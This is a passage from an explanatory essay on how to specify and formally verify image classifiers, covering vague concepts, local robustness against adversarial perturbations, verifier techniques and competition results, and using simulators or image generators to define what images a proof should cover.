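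Height is a measurement, though, and images have no such scale for cats. "Grandmother" and "stop sign" have exact definitions, but no formula picks out the photographs that show one. Whether a concept's boundary is blurred or sharp therefore doesn't determine whether it can be specified.

Vagueness does cause one difficulty of its own, and it is an old one. Ancient Greek philosophers noticed that taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap. Apply that rule often enough and a single grain is a heap. The equivalent for images is this rule:

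if x shows a cat, and no pixel value in x′ differs from the one in x by more than one level out of 256, then x′ shows a cat.

Nobody could see the difference between two such images, but 255 steps of this size are enough to turn any image into any other. A specification that contained the rule and a single photograph of a cat would therefore require the answer "cat" for every possible image, including static. The specification's writer must either let the right answer change between two images that look identical or leave some images without a required answer.

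### Writing down a blurred concept

Leaving some images without a required answer takes two formulas where there used to be one. An *inner set* contains only clear cases of cats, and a larger *outer set* contains everything that might reasonably count as one. The specification then has two parts:

- if x is in the inner set, then f(x) = cat;
- if x is outside the outer set, then f(x) ≠ cat.

Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient and necessary conditions for "pedestrian" fit this pattern. The network may give either answer for inputs that meet the necessary conditions but not the sufficient ones. This removes the difficulty about small steps as long as the gap between the two sets is wide enough.

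A proof covers nothing in the gap between the two sets, however, so a network could give opposite answers to two nearly identical images there and still pass. If someone drew the sets from McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, with the 95% and 5% cutoffs that Hampton used, the specification would not cover 324 of the 482 items. Moving the cutoffs closer together covers more cases but includes some on which people disagree. People can also differ about which cases are clear, which blurs the edge of the inner set, but this does limited harm because a writer in doubt can make that set smaller.

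Another approach gives up the division into true and false. In *fuzzy logic*, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965 with his theory of fuzzy sets, a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. In the usual version, "not" subtracts the value from 1, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. The specification could then require the network's score for "cat" to be within 0.1 of the image's true degree of membership in the set of cat images.

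Graded membership matches the feeling that some things are sort of furniture, but it requires more precision, because the writer must give each image a number instead of a yes or no. Nobody can say why a half-hidden cat should get 0.7 rather than 0.6. Grading also changes the logic. If "this is a cat" has the value 0.5, then so do "this is a cat or it isn't", which is normally certain, and "this is a cat and it isn't", which is normally impossible.

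Typicality ratings are a convenient but poor source for the numbers because they don't measure degree of membership. Using them would make a Pekinese only partly a dog and overstate the degree to which a whale is a fish. Not everyone thinks in degrees, either. Smithson (1987), in *Fuzziness and Internal Category Structure*, cites a 1975 study by Kochen in which about half the people treated graded categories as essentially all-or-nothing.

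Collections like CIFAR-10H suggest using human answers directly. Let h(x) be the share of people who would call image x a cat, and require that

|p(x) − h(x)| ≤ 0.1 for every image x,

where p(x) is the probability that the network gives to "cat". The number now has a definite meaning, and anyone can estimate it by asking people. With 50 answers per image the estimate is rough. If the true share is one half, chance alone can easily move the result by 14 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the tolerance allows. More answers would fix this, though only for images that people have actually seen. A proof about all other images needs a formula for h.

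This approach also doesn't distinguish being right from agreeing with people. Two-thirds of Hampton's participants denied that the altered zebra was a zebra, so a network that matched their judgments would have to classify it as something else. The value of h depends on who answers and how the question is worded, since "What does this look like?" and "What is this?" invite different answers about a toy. The value also doesn't separate two kinds of disagreement. A value of 0.5 may mean that the photograph is too blurred to tell, in which case a safe system should perhaps ask for another picture, or that everyone can see the object clearly but the meaning of the word doesn't determine whether it applies.

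The two sets seem the most practical of these options for a verifier. They keep the ordinary logic that verifiers already use, and they make explicit which images the proof leaves out. However, they require two formulas over pixels, and nobody has managed to write such a formula.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

All these methods deal with doubtful cases that the writer can already describe. Friedrich Waismann's 1945 paper "Verifiability" discusses cases the writer has not foreseen. Waismann imagines checking that there is a cat next door by going in, seeing the animal, stroking it and hearing it purr. If it later grew to a gigantic size, or could be revived from death, it might be a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and the way people have used the word "cat" does not settle which.

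Waismann calls this *open texture*. As Shapiro and Roberts define it, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor any other fact determines whether it applies. Waismann distinguishes this from vagueness: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." People can set a cutoff height for "tall" because they know where its use is unclear, but they can't write a rule for a possibility that has not occurred to them.

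Shapiro and Roberts also quote the example of "mother" from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, so nobody had to ask which of the two made her the mother. Although the word wasn't vague, its use relied on an assumption that technology later made false.

Not everyone accepts that "cat" has open texture. A widely held view is that words for natural kinds pick out real divisions in nature, and that scientists will eventually determine which side a strange case falls on. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on the metaphysics, but they reply that biology is concerned with creatures on this planet, or at least with creatures of similar ancestry, and need not decide every imaginable case. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* raises a different objection, that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions of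 meaning from questions of knowledge. With the cat next door, for example, there may be no fact about whether the animal is a cat, or there may be one that its observers haven't discovered.

Pixel space for a given image size contains every image a camera could record at that size, so no new input can appear, and a formula classifies all of them in advance. Waismann's cat is not a problem for a specification of appearance, because a photograph taken before the animal grew looks like a cat whatever the animal turns out to be.

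But the right answer for an image can still become uncertain later. Someone who wrote rules for labelling cat photographs in 2005 had little reason to consider lifelike pictures of cats that never existed, which image generators now produce in large numbers. Such a picture probably counts as a cat for a photo search, but not for a survey of strays. The 2005 rules might accept it in both cases, because their author never had to distinguish a photograph from something that looks like one.

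According to Shapiro and Roberts, when such a case arrives, people may decide it one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms, as they did with "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Engineers can do the same with a specification, but they have to notice the case first. They can't learn of it from the old proof, which remains correct about the old formula. They also have to run the verifier again after each amendment.

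## Do labelled photographs and proofs about small changes amount to a specification?

One can build the inner set of clear cases without describing it in words, by starting with photographs that everyone agrees show a cat and adding every image that differs from one of them too little to matter. A verifier can take as input a collection of such photographs, each with its own small region of pixel space, and most work on verifying image classifiers relies on a collection like this. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a network only needs to behave well on the inputs it will actually receive, but those inputs usually have no precise mathematical definition. People therefore approximate them with small regions around the training examples.

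The requirement for one such region is the local robustness mentioned earlier. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), so that one of the 256 levels is a step of 1/255. For a photograph x₀ labelled "cat" and a chosen distance ε, the requirement is

for every image x, if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then f(x) = cat.

All 150,528 values may change at once, as long as none changes by more than ε. The precondition is a list of intervals, like the one for the aircraft networks, but it has 150,528 intervals, each centred on one of the photograph's values.

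Interest in this property grew after Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that imperceptible changes to an image can alter an accurate network's output. Researchers call such an altered image an *adversarial example*. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a network can't learn robustness from data alone, because it concerns images that are not in the data.

### How a verifier proves it

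Carrying bounds from layer to layer, as described earlier, can give too loose a result even for an invented network with only two pixel values. Suppose the photograph's pixel values are a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and each can change by up to ε = 0.1, so that a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.3 and 0.5. One layer computes u = a + b and v = a − b, replacing any negative result with zero. The next computes m = u − v − 0.5, the amount by which the score for "cat" exceeds the score for "dog". The verifier has to show that m is positive for all values of a and b in these ranges.

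Simple bounds put u between 0.8 and 1.2 and v between 0 and 0.4, so m lies between −0.1 and 0.7. Because the lower bound is negative, these bounds don't prove that the network always answers "cat". But that lower bound combines u = 0.8 with v = 0.4, which can't occur together because the first requires a = 0.5 and the second requires a = 0.7. A better verifier tracks how u and v depend on a and b. Neither u nor v can be negative here, so m = (a + b) − (a − b) − 0.5 = 2b − 0.5, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Since m is always positive, the network answers "cat" everywhere in the region.

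Larger networks rarely simplify this neatly, because many units have a positive output in one part of the region and zero output in another. If a unit's sum s can range from −1 to 2, the graph of its output z bends at s = 0. The verifier can enclose the graph between the straight lines z = 0 and z = ⅔(s + 1), then continue with these looser bounds. It can also split the problem at s = 0 so that neither case contains the bend, but splitting on fifty such units could produce about a million billion cases. A verifier's speed therefore depends on how many cases it can settle at once.

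α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the verification competition in both 2025 and 2026, combines these steps. It optimises its bounds before splitting, and runs much of the calculation on graphics processors.

### What verifiers can certify

The competition's photograph problems indicate the current scale of verification. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a group of problems about vision transformers, a design common in current image models. The proposers reduced the networks to two or three layers, and the reduced networks classify only about 60% of the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Each problem sets ε at 1/255, a single brightness level, and allows 100 seconds. The 2026 contest included this group again.

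Other groups use networks with up to 19 convolutional layers on small pictures sorted into 100 or 200 classes. One group uses a simplified version of YOLO, an object detector, on 52-by-52-pixel pictures. That group requires the detector to still find the same object in at least one of its boxes after any allowed change.

For these problems, the proposers removed the pictures that a basic method could already verify, and for the transformers they also removed those for which an attack found a counterexample. The remaining pictures are deliberately hard, so a verifier's success rate on them is not the share of ordinary photographs it could certify.

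Verifiers have bugs, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives only 10 for a right one. In 2025 every problem in one group had a hidden counterexample, so a tool that reported a proof for any of them was probably faulty. Rounding also causes trouble. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a tiny margin, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could receive credit. Ladner and colleagues report that since 2026 only a counterexample that meets every condition exactly can overturn another tool's proof.

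NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, now includes a method that scales better to large networks but provides only a probabilistic guarantee.

### A cat one pixel to the left

Suppose ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight times the distance in the transformer problems. If a black cat against a white wall moves one pixel to the left, the pixels along one edge of the cat change from white to black. Their values change by 1, about 32 times ε, and one such pixel is enough to put the new picture outside the proved region. Even if the edge is blurred, so that the brightness rises evenly from 0 to 1 over ten pixels, the move changes each value by 0.1, still more than three times ε. Few people would notice that the cat had moved, but the proof doesn't apply to the new picture.

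Each value can take up to 17 levels (the original, eight darker and eight brighter), so the region can contain up to 17 to the power of 150,528 images, a number with more than 185,000 digits. But practically all of them are the same photograph with faint static added.

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) called the usual approach "data as specification" and measured the problem with it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They compared a picture of a 1 that the network had not seen in training with the closest training picture, and the two differed by about 0.53 at the pixel where they differed most. But changing the training picture by at most 0.2 at any pixel was enough to make the network classify it as an 8. A valid proof centred on the training picture therefore cannot extend as far as 0.2, so it cannot cover the unseen picture.

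The example is typical of the collection. For every digit, even the two most similar pictures differed by much more than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 competition. Geng and colleagues conclude that regions around the training images cover 0% of the unseen test images.

A network could therefore satisfy all these requirements and still fail on the next photograph of a cat. Ordinary testing on new photographs at least gives an estimate of how often that will happen. A robustness proof gives certainty about a great many images, but nearly all of them are images that only an attacker would produce, which makes the proof worth having for someone worried about attackers.

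### Changes that alter what people see

Increasing ε to fix this would make the regions start to include images that no longer deserve the label. In the extreme case where ε is 0.5, a grey picture with every value at 0.5 lies within ε of every possible image, so the specification would require the network to call it a 3 because of one labelled picture and an 8 because of another. More generally, if two pictures with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, the picture halfway between them falls into both regions, so no network can meet the specification.

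Smaller values of ε can avoid the contradiction and still be too large. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020) looked for such cases among the MNIST digits. With an ε of 0.4, someone can dim white ink to 0.6 and lighten black paper to 0.4, which leaves little contrast between them. They wrote a program that altered 100 digits, using for each the closest picture of a different digit after small shifts and rotations. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. They then asked 40 people to label a mix of altered and unaltered digits, and counted a change as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new digit.

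| Largest change allowed (ε) | How the digits were altered | Share that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | by program | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | by program | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, with a proof that it correctly labels at least 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the digits altered by program, the network's labels matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On those altered by hand, they matched people's labels 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct, but the specification required the network to keep labelling a picture as a 3 after someone had turned it into a 5.

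Training a network towards such a specification can make its labels match people's less often. Among the digits that people relabelled at ε = 0.4, an ordinary network matched people's labels on 51%. Five networks designed to resist small changes of various kinds matched them on between 8% and 27%, because they had learned to ignore differences that matter to people. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training reduced the problem, but the networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

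This is strong evidence against ε = 0.4 for digits, but the values used for photographs are much smaller. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which changes of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and another in which changes of 25/255 fooled people labelling CIFAR-10. Neither result shows that 8/255 is too large, and the competition's 1/255 seems safer. At those distances, the more serious objection is that the region contains so few of the pictures people care about.

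No single ε is right for every picture. An ε small enough to protect a tiny object in the background also excludes harmless changes to a large one. A perfect measure of distance would always put two pictures of cats closer together than a picture of a cat and a picture of anything else, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one could classify any new picture without error by comparing it with one labelled picture from each class and choosing the label of the nearest.

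That gives the circularity argument about pedestrians a precise form, with the same limit: a measure that is usually right could still be useful.

### Naming the changes

A specification can instead list the kinds of change after which a photograph of a cat still shows a cat. For brightness, one can add the same number c, between −0.2 and 0.2, to every pixel value, then set any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. Each value can then change by up to 51/255, more than six times 8/255. Verification may even be easier, because the verifier can treat the addition as an extra layer in front of the network, with c as the only input that varies.

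Shifting a picture by whole pixels is also manageable. Shifts of up to ten pixels in each direction produce 21 × 21 = 441 pictures, and the verifier can check a small region around each, provided someone specifies what fills the gap at the edge. Rotation is harder because each pixel value follows an irregular curve as the angle changes, and the verifier has to bound all those curves.

The 2025 competition had two groups of this general kind. One asks whether an image classifier for indoor robots keeps its answer when the camera moves very slightly. The other uses a trained image generator to slant a handwritten digit by varying amounts, so its proofs cover only what that generator can draw. (The next section considers what happens when a generator or simulator defines the images.)

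Named changes allow large movements through pixel space, but only in a few directions. Brightening and tilting a photograph of a tabby never produces the same tabby seen from behind. Someone must also decide how far each change may go. A 6 rotated by half a turn is a 9, so a specification for digits that allows every rotation is wrong. Setting these limits is the same problem as choosing ε, although an angle is much easier to discuss than a distance in pixel space.

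Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) chose the limits by experiment in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. About 2,000 people looked at pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether each picture showed a car. The researchers had altered the pictures in eight ways, including adding frost, blur or noise and changing the brightness. They used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each kind of change, and five people judged each picture.

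The same increase in brightness can make a dark photograph clearer but wash out a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore ignored the settings used to alter each picture and scored it with standard formulas that estimate how much visible information it has lost. The score runs from 0, for no visible damage, towards 1. People began to recognise significantly fewer cars than in the unaltered pictures at scores of 0.84 for frost, 0.91 for random noise and 0.48 for shifts in colour.

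Up to that limit, a network must be at least as accurate on the changed pictures as on the originals. A second requirement is only that the network's answers stay as consistent as people's do, so checking it needs no labels. None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though many came close. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, was right on about 99.5% of the originals and 99.1% of the pictures with added noise.

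The limits come from an experiment that anyone who doubts the 0.84 can repeat. But the requirement concerns average accuracy over a collection of photographs, and Hu and colleagues check it by sampling. A verifier needs a requirement about every image, such as "for every amount of frost with a score up to 0.84, the answer stays the same". The human limits don't support that requirement because they are also averages, and nobody may be able to recognise some pictures with scores below 0.84. The verifier would also have to handle the formulas for visible damage, which are far more complicated than a list of intervals.

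The limits don't transfer easily, either. The limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on the smaller and blurrier CIFAR-10 pictures. All the limits come from a task about cars, so a specification for cats would need its own experiment.

### What the examples leave open

All these regions start from a photograph that somebody has labelled, and a label doesn't show what the person meant by it. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described the difficulty in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "animal" or a part of a rabbit. A photograph labelled "cat" is equally consistent with the label meaning "cat", "pet" or "furry thing on a sofa".

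Labelling more photographs rules out some definitions of "cat" but never leaves only one. However many images people label, each other possible image can count as a cat or not without contradicting any label.

*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) turns Quine's problem into a test for vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. It treats a concept as a set of attributes, and a picture shows the concept if it has all of them. A picture with ten attributes fits 1,023 concepts, one for every way of choosing at least one attribute. A second picture, labelled as not showing the concept, rules out every concept whose attributes all appear in it. If it shares nine of the ten attributes with the first, it rules out 511 concepts and leaves 512.

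The narrowest concept requires all ten attributes, and only a further positive example that lacks one of them can rule it out, however many ordinary negative examples there are. Local robustness is close to this narrowest concept, since under it only an image almost identical to a labelled photograph counts as a cat.

In their main test, Ogata and colleagues used artificial animal pictures whose shape, texture and pattern they controlled. In each of the 1,809 problems, a model saw one positive example and a few negative ones, then classified eight new pictures. The score averages accuracy on positive and negative pictures, so guessing would score 50%. With only the labelled pictures, Gemini 4 Argon scored 74.8% and GPT-6.1 Terra 71.4%. When also told that the concept was a single shape, texture or pattern, they scored 90.4% and 88.6%.

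The labelled pictures were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from information about what kind of concept to look for. The models rarely had difficulty applying a known concept. When Ogata and colleagues supplied the rule, 13 of the 16 openly available models they tested made no mistakes, although none had scored above about 67% when it had to infer it.

They also used photographs of 297 recently described species, mostly animals. Both commercial models scored above 92% when the negative examples and the pictures to be rejected shared only a phylum, a very broad group, with the target species. Both scored about 76% when those pictures came from the same genus and so showed close relatives. A collection of labelled cats and sofas has a similar weakness, since it doesn't show whether a fox is a cat.

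The study measures how well models guess concepts, so it doesn't bear directly on proofs, but it illustrates how much depends on unstated assumptions. People who learn a word from a few examples already have ideas about which differences matter. The only such idea in local robustness is that small differences in pixel values don't matter, which is usually true but leaves out nearly everything people know about cats.

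### Using the network's own categories

A trained classifier has already made a guess about how the labelled examples extend to other images. Geng and colleagues propose building the specification from that guess. In the networks they consider, a unit is active if its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. They run all the training pictures of a digit through the network and note which units are active in at least 99% of them and which are inactive in at least 99%. These units form the digit's *neural activation pattern*, and the pattern ignores the rest. For the digit 1, the specification is then

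for every image x, if x follows the pattern for 1, then f(x) = 1.

The region can have a complicated shape and doesn't need a photograph at its centre. The pattern also makes the proof easier because it fixes many units as active or inactive, which makes those units linear.

The verifier Marabou proved this statement for the digit 1 over the whole of pixel space. Of the 1,135 unseen test pictures of a 1, 959 (84%) follow the pattern. Nothing based on distances from the training pictures had covered any of them. 1,124 of the test pictures follow a looser pattern, built only from units that behaved the same way for every training picture of a 1, but Marabou found counterexamples when it used that pattern. Marabou also proved that no image can follow the 99% patterns of two different digits.

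Photographs were harder. Geng and colleagues took seven CIFAR-10 cases, each with a known counterexample within 0.012 of the picture, and considered only altered images that also followed the right pattern. With patterns based on 90% agreement, they proved three of the seven for changes of up to 0.12, ten times as large, but each proof ruled out only one wrong label.

Geng and colleagues suggest that their pattern is, to some extent, a reasonable definition of a 1 that a machine can check. None of the 8,865 test pictures of other digits followed the pattern, which supports their suggestion for real handwriting. But some images that follow it show no digit at all, and they call these garbage images. The proof establishes that the network answers "1" for those too, though no answer is correct.

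The more serious weakness is that the definition comes from the network under verification. If a network has learned to treat foxes as cats, foxes may well follow its pattern for cats, and the verifier can then prove that everything following the pattern gets the answer "cat". The definition is still more informative than calling a cat image whatever the network labels a cat, because a network can fail the test and people can count how many real cats follow the pattern. But a successful proof mainly shows that the network's inner workings agree with its answers, so catching the mistake about foxes requires a definition from another source. Nobody can tell from a list of active units that the pattern includes foxes, and retraining the network changes what those units respond to, so the definition must be rebuilt each time.

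## Can a simulator or an image generator supply the definition?

A simulator can provide a definition that is independent of the network being verified. The user describes a scene, such as a wet road at dusk with one pedestrian 12 metres ahead, and the simulator draws the picture. The description already records that the picture shows a pedestrian, so nobody has to work that out from the pixels.

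Formally, the simulator (or a trained image generator) serves as a *rendering function* g, which turns a scene description s into an image g(s). The claim "for every image x of a pedestrian, f(x) = pedestrian", which no verifier could use, then becomes

for every scene description s that contains a pedestrian, f(g(s)) = pedestrian.

The precondition now applies to the description s, where "contains a pedestrian" is an entry in a list, as easy to check as the distance in an aircraft rule. The verifier treats g followed by f as one function and looks for a description that makes it fail.

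This also defines "pedestrian image" in terms of pixels. An image x is a pedestrian image if g(s) = x for some description s that contains a pedestrian. The circularity argument is weaker here, because drawing a pedestrian from a description doesn't require anyone to recognise one. Whoever modelled the simulator's human figures decided what a leg looks like, and g turns that decision into pixels. This solves the grounding problem, but only for images that g can draw.

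### Requirements about scenes

Seshia and colleagues use rendering to define a better kind of robustness. Their *semantic robustness* requires similar scenes to get similar answers:

for all s and s′, if s ≈ s′ then f(g(s)) ≈ f(g(s′)).

The sign ≈ means "is similar to", and similarity can be defined differently for scenes and for answers. When the black cat in the earlier example moved one pixel to the left, the new picture fell outside the proved region. In a scene description, the same shift moves the cat by perhaps a centimetre, so semantic robustness covers it.

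Seshia and colleagues deliberately leave ≈ undefined because they think much work remains on describing scenes and on how rendering relates to a network's behaviour. Whoever defines it must decide which differences between scenes are small. Moving a pedestrian 20 centimetres usually doesn't matter, but it does if the move takes her off the kerb and the network has to report people in the road. The condition is also only a partial specification.

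Girard-Satabin and colleagues require more in CAMUS, their framework for specifying perception with simulators. They split a car's software into a perception module p, which reads the image, and a reasoning module r, which decides how to drive. The perception module must recover the description from the picture:

for every s, p(g(s)) = s.

Exact recovery is unrealistic for a quantity like distance, so they also give a version with a tolerance ε:

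for every s, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖s − p(g(s))‖ measures how far the recovered description is from the true one. The module can also ignore details that don't affect driving and return only, say, the number of pedestrians and their positions. The reasoning module then works on named quantities, as the aircraft networks do, and gets its own proof. If the car is sold in a country with different traffic rules, engineers only have to verify r again.

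Neither version of the condition can be met if two very different scenes produce the same image. Suppose a child is completely hidden behind a parked van in one scene and absent from the other. The module gives the same answer for both images, and that answer can be within ε of both descriptions only if the descriptions are within 2ε of each other. Girard-Satabin and colleagues say that the version with a tolerance doesn't need a different image for every scene, but that is true only when scenes that share an image are nearly alike. The specification's writer could instead require detection only when at least, say, 30% of the child's body is visible, which a simulator can calculate.

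### A proof about white pixels

Girard-Satabin and colleagues tested their framework on a toy version of a car's camera. Their simulator is a short program that takes the number and positions of obstacles and draws a black N×N-pixel picture with one white pixel for each obstacle. The lower half of the picture is a danger zone. A small network must output "change direction" if the zone contains an obstacle and "no change" otherwise.

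They translated the trained network into logic and used general-purpose solvers to search for a picture with an obstacle in the danger zone for which the network fails to output "change direction". Z3 proved that no such picture exists for N = 3, 5 or 7, taking 0.04, 30 and 434 seconds respectively. CVC4 proved it for N = 3 and 5 but timed out after an hour on N = 7, and two other solvers solved none of the three cases.

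The network for 7-by-7 pictures was trained on only 500 examples. The solver's only condition on the input was that each pixel be 0 or 1, which allows 2^49 pictures, or about 563 trillion, far too many to test one by one.

The toy problem avoids the hard part, though, because "there is an obstacle in the danger zone" already has a definition in pixels. If the pixels in the zone are x₁ to xₖ, it is

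x₁ = 1 ∨ x₂ = 1 ∨ … ∨ xₖ = 1.

A programmer could write the detector directly from this line. Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge that the toy problem has a formal characterisation of an obstacle. They leave translating a simulator into logic for future work, so the solver never reasoned about g. They estimate that a realistic driving simulator might need thousands or millions of parameters. A verifier would have to work through all the code that turns those parameters into an image.

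They also planned to check that the network raises no false alarms, but their published results cover only missed obstacles. A network that always outputs "change direction" would pass the missed-obstacle check.

### Replacing the simulator with a network

A trained image generator is easier for a verifier to handle than a simulator, since it can consist of the same additions, multiplications and cut-offs as the network under verification. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, joined such a generator to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and verified the pair. (Sydney Katz led this work; Guy Katz led the earlier study of collision avoidance.)

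The aircraft is a Cessna 208B that taxis at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its right wing. From each picture, the controller estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre (p) and its heading error (θ), then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ to turn the aircraft back towards the centreline. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and ends up near its centre. Both properties are easy to state in metres, but the proof has to cover every picture the camera might take, which they note would mean defining all the images that look like a runway.

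Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, covering 200 metres of one runway, and shrank each to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They used these to train a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which a generator produces pictures while a second network learns to distinguish them from the training pictures, and each improves by competing with the other. The generator received p, θ and two *latent variables*, numbers between −1 and 1 that stand for whatever else can vary in the picture, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. The team then trained a simpler network, with four layers of 256 units, to imitate the generator, because verifiers could not handle the original design.

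The generator and controller together form a network with four inputs instead of 128. The method divides the input space into cells, and with 128 pixels as inputs, even splitting each pixel's range in two would give 2 to the power of 128 cells, far too many to check. Katz and colleagues divided p and θ into 128 intervals each, which gives 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, the verifier bounded the steering angles that the controller could output for any picture the generator could produce there. They combined these bounds with the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could enter next, then repeated the calculation from those cells.

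The calculation overestimates where the aircraft can go, so it can guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway but can't show that it leaves. The guarantee held from any starting position on the runway as long as the heading error was reasonably small. The inconclusive cases were near the edges with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

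This result is much more substantial than the one for white pixels, because it covers a property people care about and nobody had to write a formula for "runway". But it applies only to tiny greyscale images of one stretch of tarmac, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day for later work.

### Learning the changes instead of the scene

Drawing a whole scene may be unnecessary if the aim is to prove that a network copes with fog or a change of lighting. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start with pairs of pictures, where one is an altered version of the other. They train a generator that takes a picture x and a list of numbers z, and returns an altered picture g(z, x). The allowed changes to x are then

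S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

This has the same form as local robustness, but ε limits the change in z instead of the change in the pixels. A small change in z can turn a clear picture into a foggy one, which changes nearly every pixel. The pairs of pictures show what fog does, so nobody has to write a formula for it.

Wong and Kolter learned 12 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 pictures, including fog and blur, and learned changes of lighting from about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. They then searched the learned set for damage that would fool a classifier. With ε at 3.9, a network trained to resist such damage classified 66% of the pictures correctly, compared with 18% for an ordinary network. These figures come from attacks, so a better attack could lower them. Wong and Kolter also certified some networks with randomised smoothing, which takes a vote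 over many random changes and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

The method needs a labelled photograph to start from, so it enlarges the region around each known cat without defining cats in general. Someone must also choose ε. Wong and Kolter used three values, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the codes for the damaged pictures. This is more principled than guessing, but it still depends on which pictures they had.

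### How far the method has grown

Researchers have since applied the combination of generator and controller to other systems, but the computation required still limits its use. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes traditional verification tools as too computationally demanding for realistic networks. The generator's design can also make verification difficult. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), earlier work on verifying networks through generators assumed that both networks consist of straight-line pieces, but many generators use smooth curves. Existing methods for such curves bounded them only once, so they could make no further progress if the bounds were too loose.

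*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that the camera also loosens the bounds on what the controller will do, because a wide cell of positions produces a wide range of pictures. It addresses this by splitting cells according to the controller's actions and removing the latent variables, so that the generator produces exactly one picture for each physical state.

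A generator that draws one picture per position makes verification easier, but it ignores everything that can change while the aircraft stays still. It can show a runway at noon or at dusk, but not both. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) makes this objection and restores the variation. It reports that verifiers had left earlier systems with GANs partly unresolved. In two case studies, its generator reproduced unseen camera frames more faithfully than the GANs, with up to 130 times fewer parameters.

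*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) verifies a driving controller directly over regions of a trained generator's latent variables. It also builds further versions for changes in brightness and motion blur.

Much of this progress has come from making the generator smaller or leaving out variation so that the verifier can handle it. The image generators that can draw a convincing cat in any pose have instead become very large.

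### Testing with a large generator

Someone who is willing to forgo proof can use one of those large generators. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) write each requirement as an "if … then" sentence using a fixed glossary of features. One requirement is that if the single real animal has feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, then the network shall label it as some kind of bird. The precondition has the same structure as the hand-written formula for cats.

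Their method gives the words a meaning in pixels in three steps:

- A program labels the training pictures with terms from the glossary. For animals, it asks a model that answers questions about pictures whether each animal has feathers, and so on.
- The pictures that satisfy the precondition serve as examples for adapting Flux, a large generator that draws pictures from text.
- The adapted generator draws new pictures from the text of the precondition, and a program checks whether the network's answers satisfy the requirement.

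Mozumder and colleagues tested 23 requirements about digits, faces, driving and animals. They generated ten batches of 1,000 pictures for each requirement. Three leading image classifiers chose an acceptable animal for 93.7% to 99.5% of the animal pictures. The researchers found failures for 17 of the 19 requirements in the other domains.

As with the aircraft rules, some failures revealed a problem with the requirement. One rule required the car to slow down when a red or yellow light controls its lane. The driving network often broke this rule when the light was far down the road, and the investigators suggest adding a distance limit, such as 25 metres. All three animal classifiers sometimes answered "daisy" for a picture that fitted the rule for insects. One such picture showed a moth on a daisy. The classifier could give only one label, and the rule didn't allow for the possibility that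 the flower might be the more obvious subject.

None of this is proof, and no current verifier could realistically cover every picture that Flux can generate. Flux has 12 billion parameters, about 87 times as many as the image classifier VGGNet-16.

### Real images that the generator cannot draw

A proof about f(g(s)) covers every image that g can generate, including combinations that no tester would think of. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. If a simulator allows any colour of truck and any sky, a proof has to cover that combination.

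The proof doesn't cover real images that g can't draw, even if they look very similar to ones it can. A poor generator therefore makes the proof easier but less meaningful. In the extreme case, if a generator drew the same picture for every scene that contains a cat, the verifier would need to check only that picture, and a network that recognised no other cat would pass.

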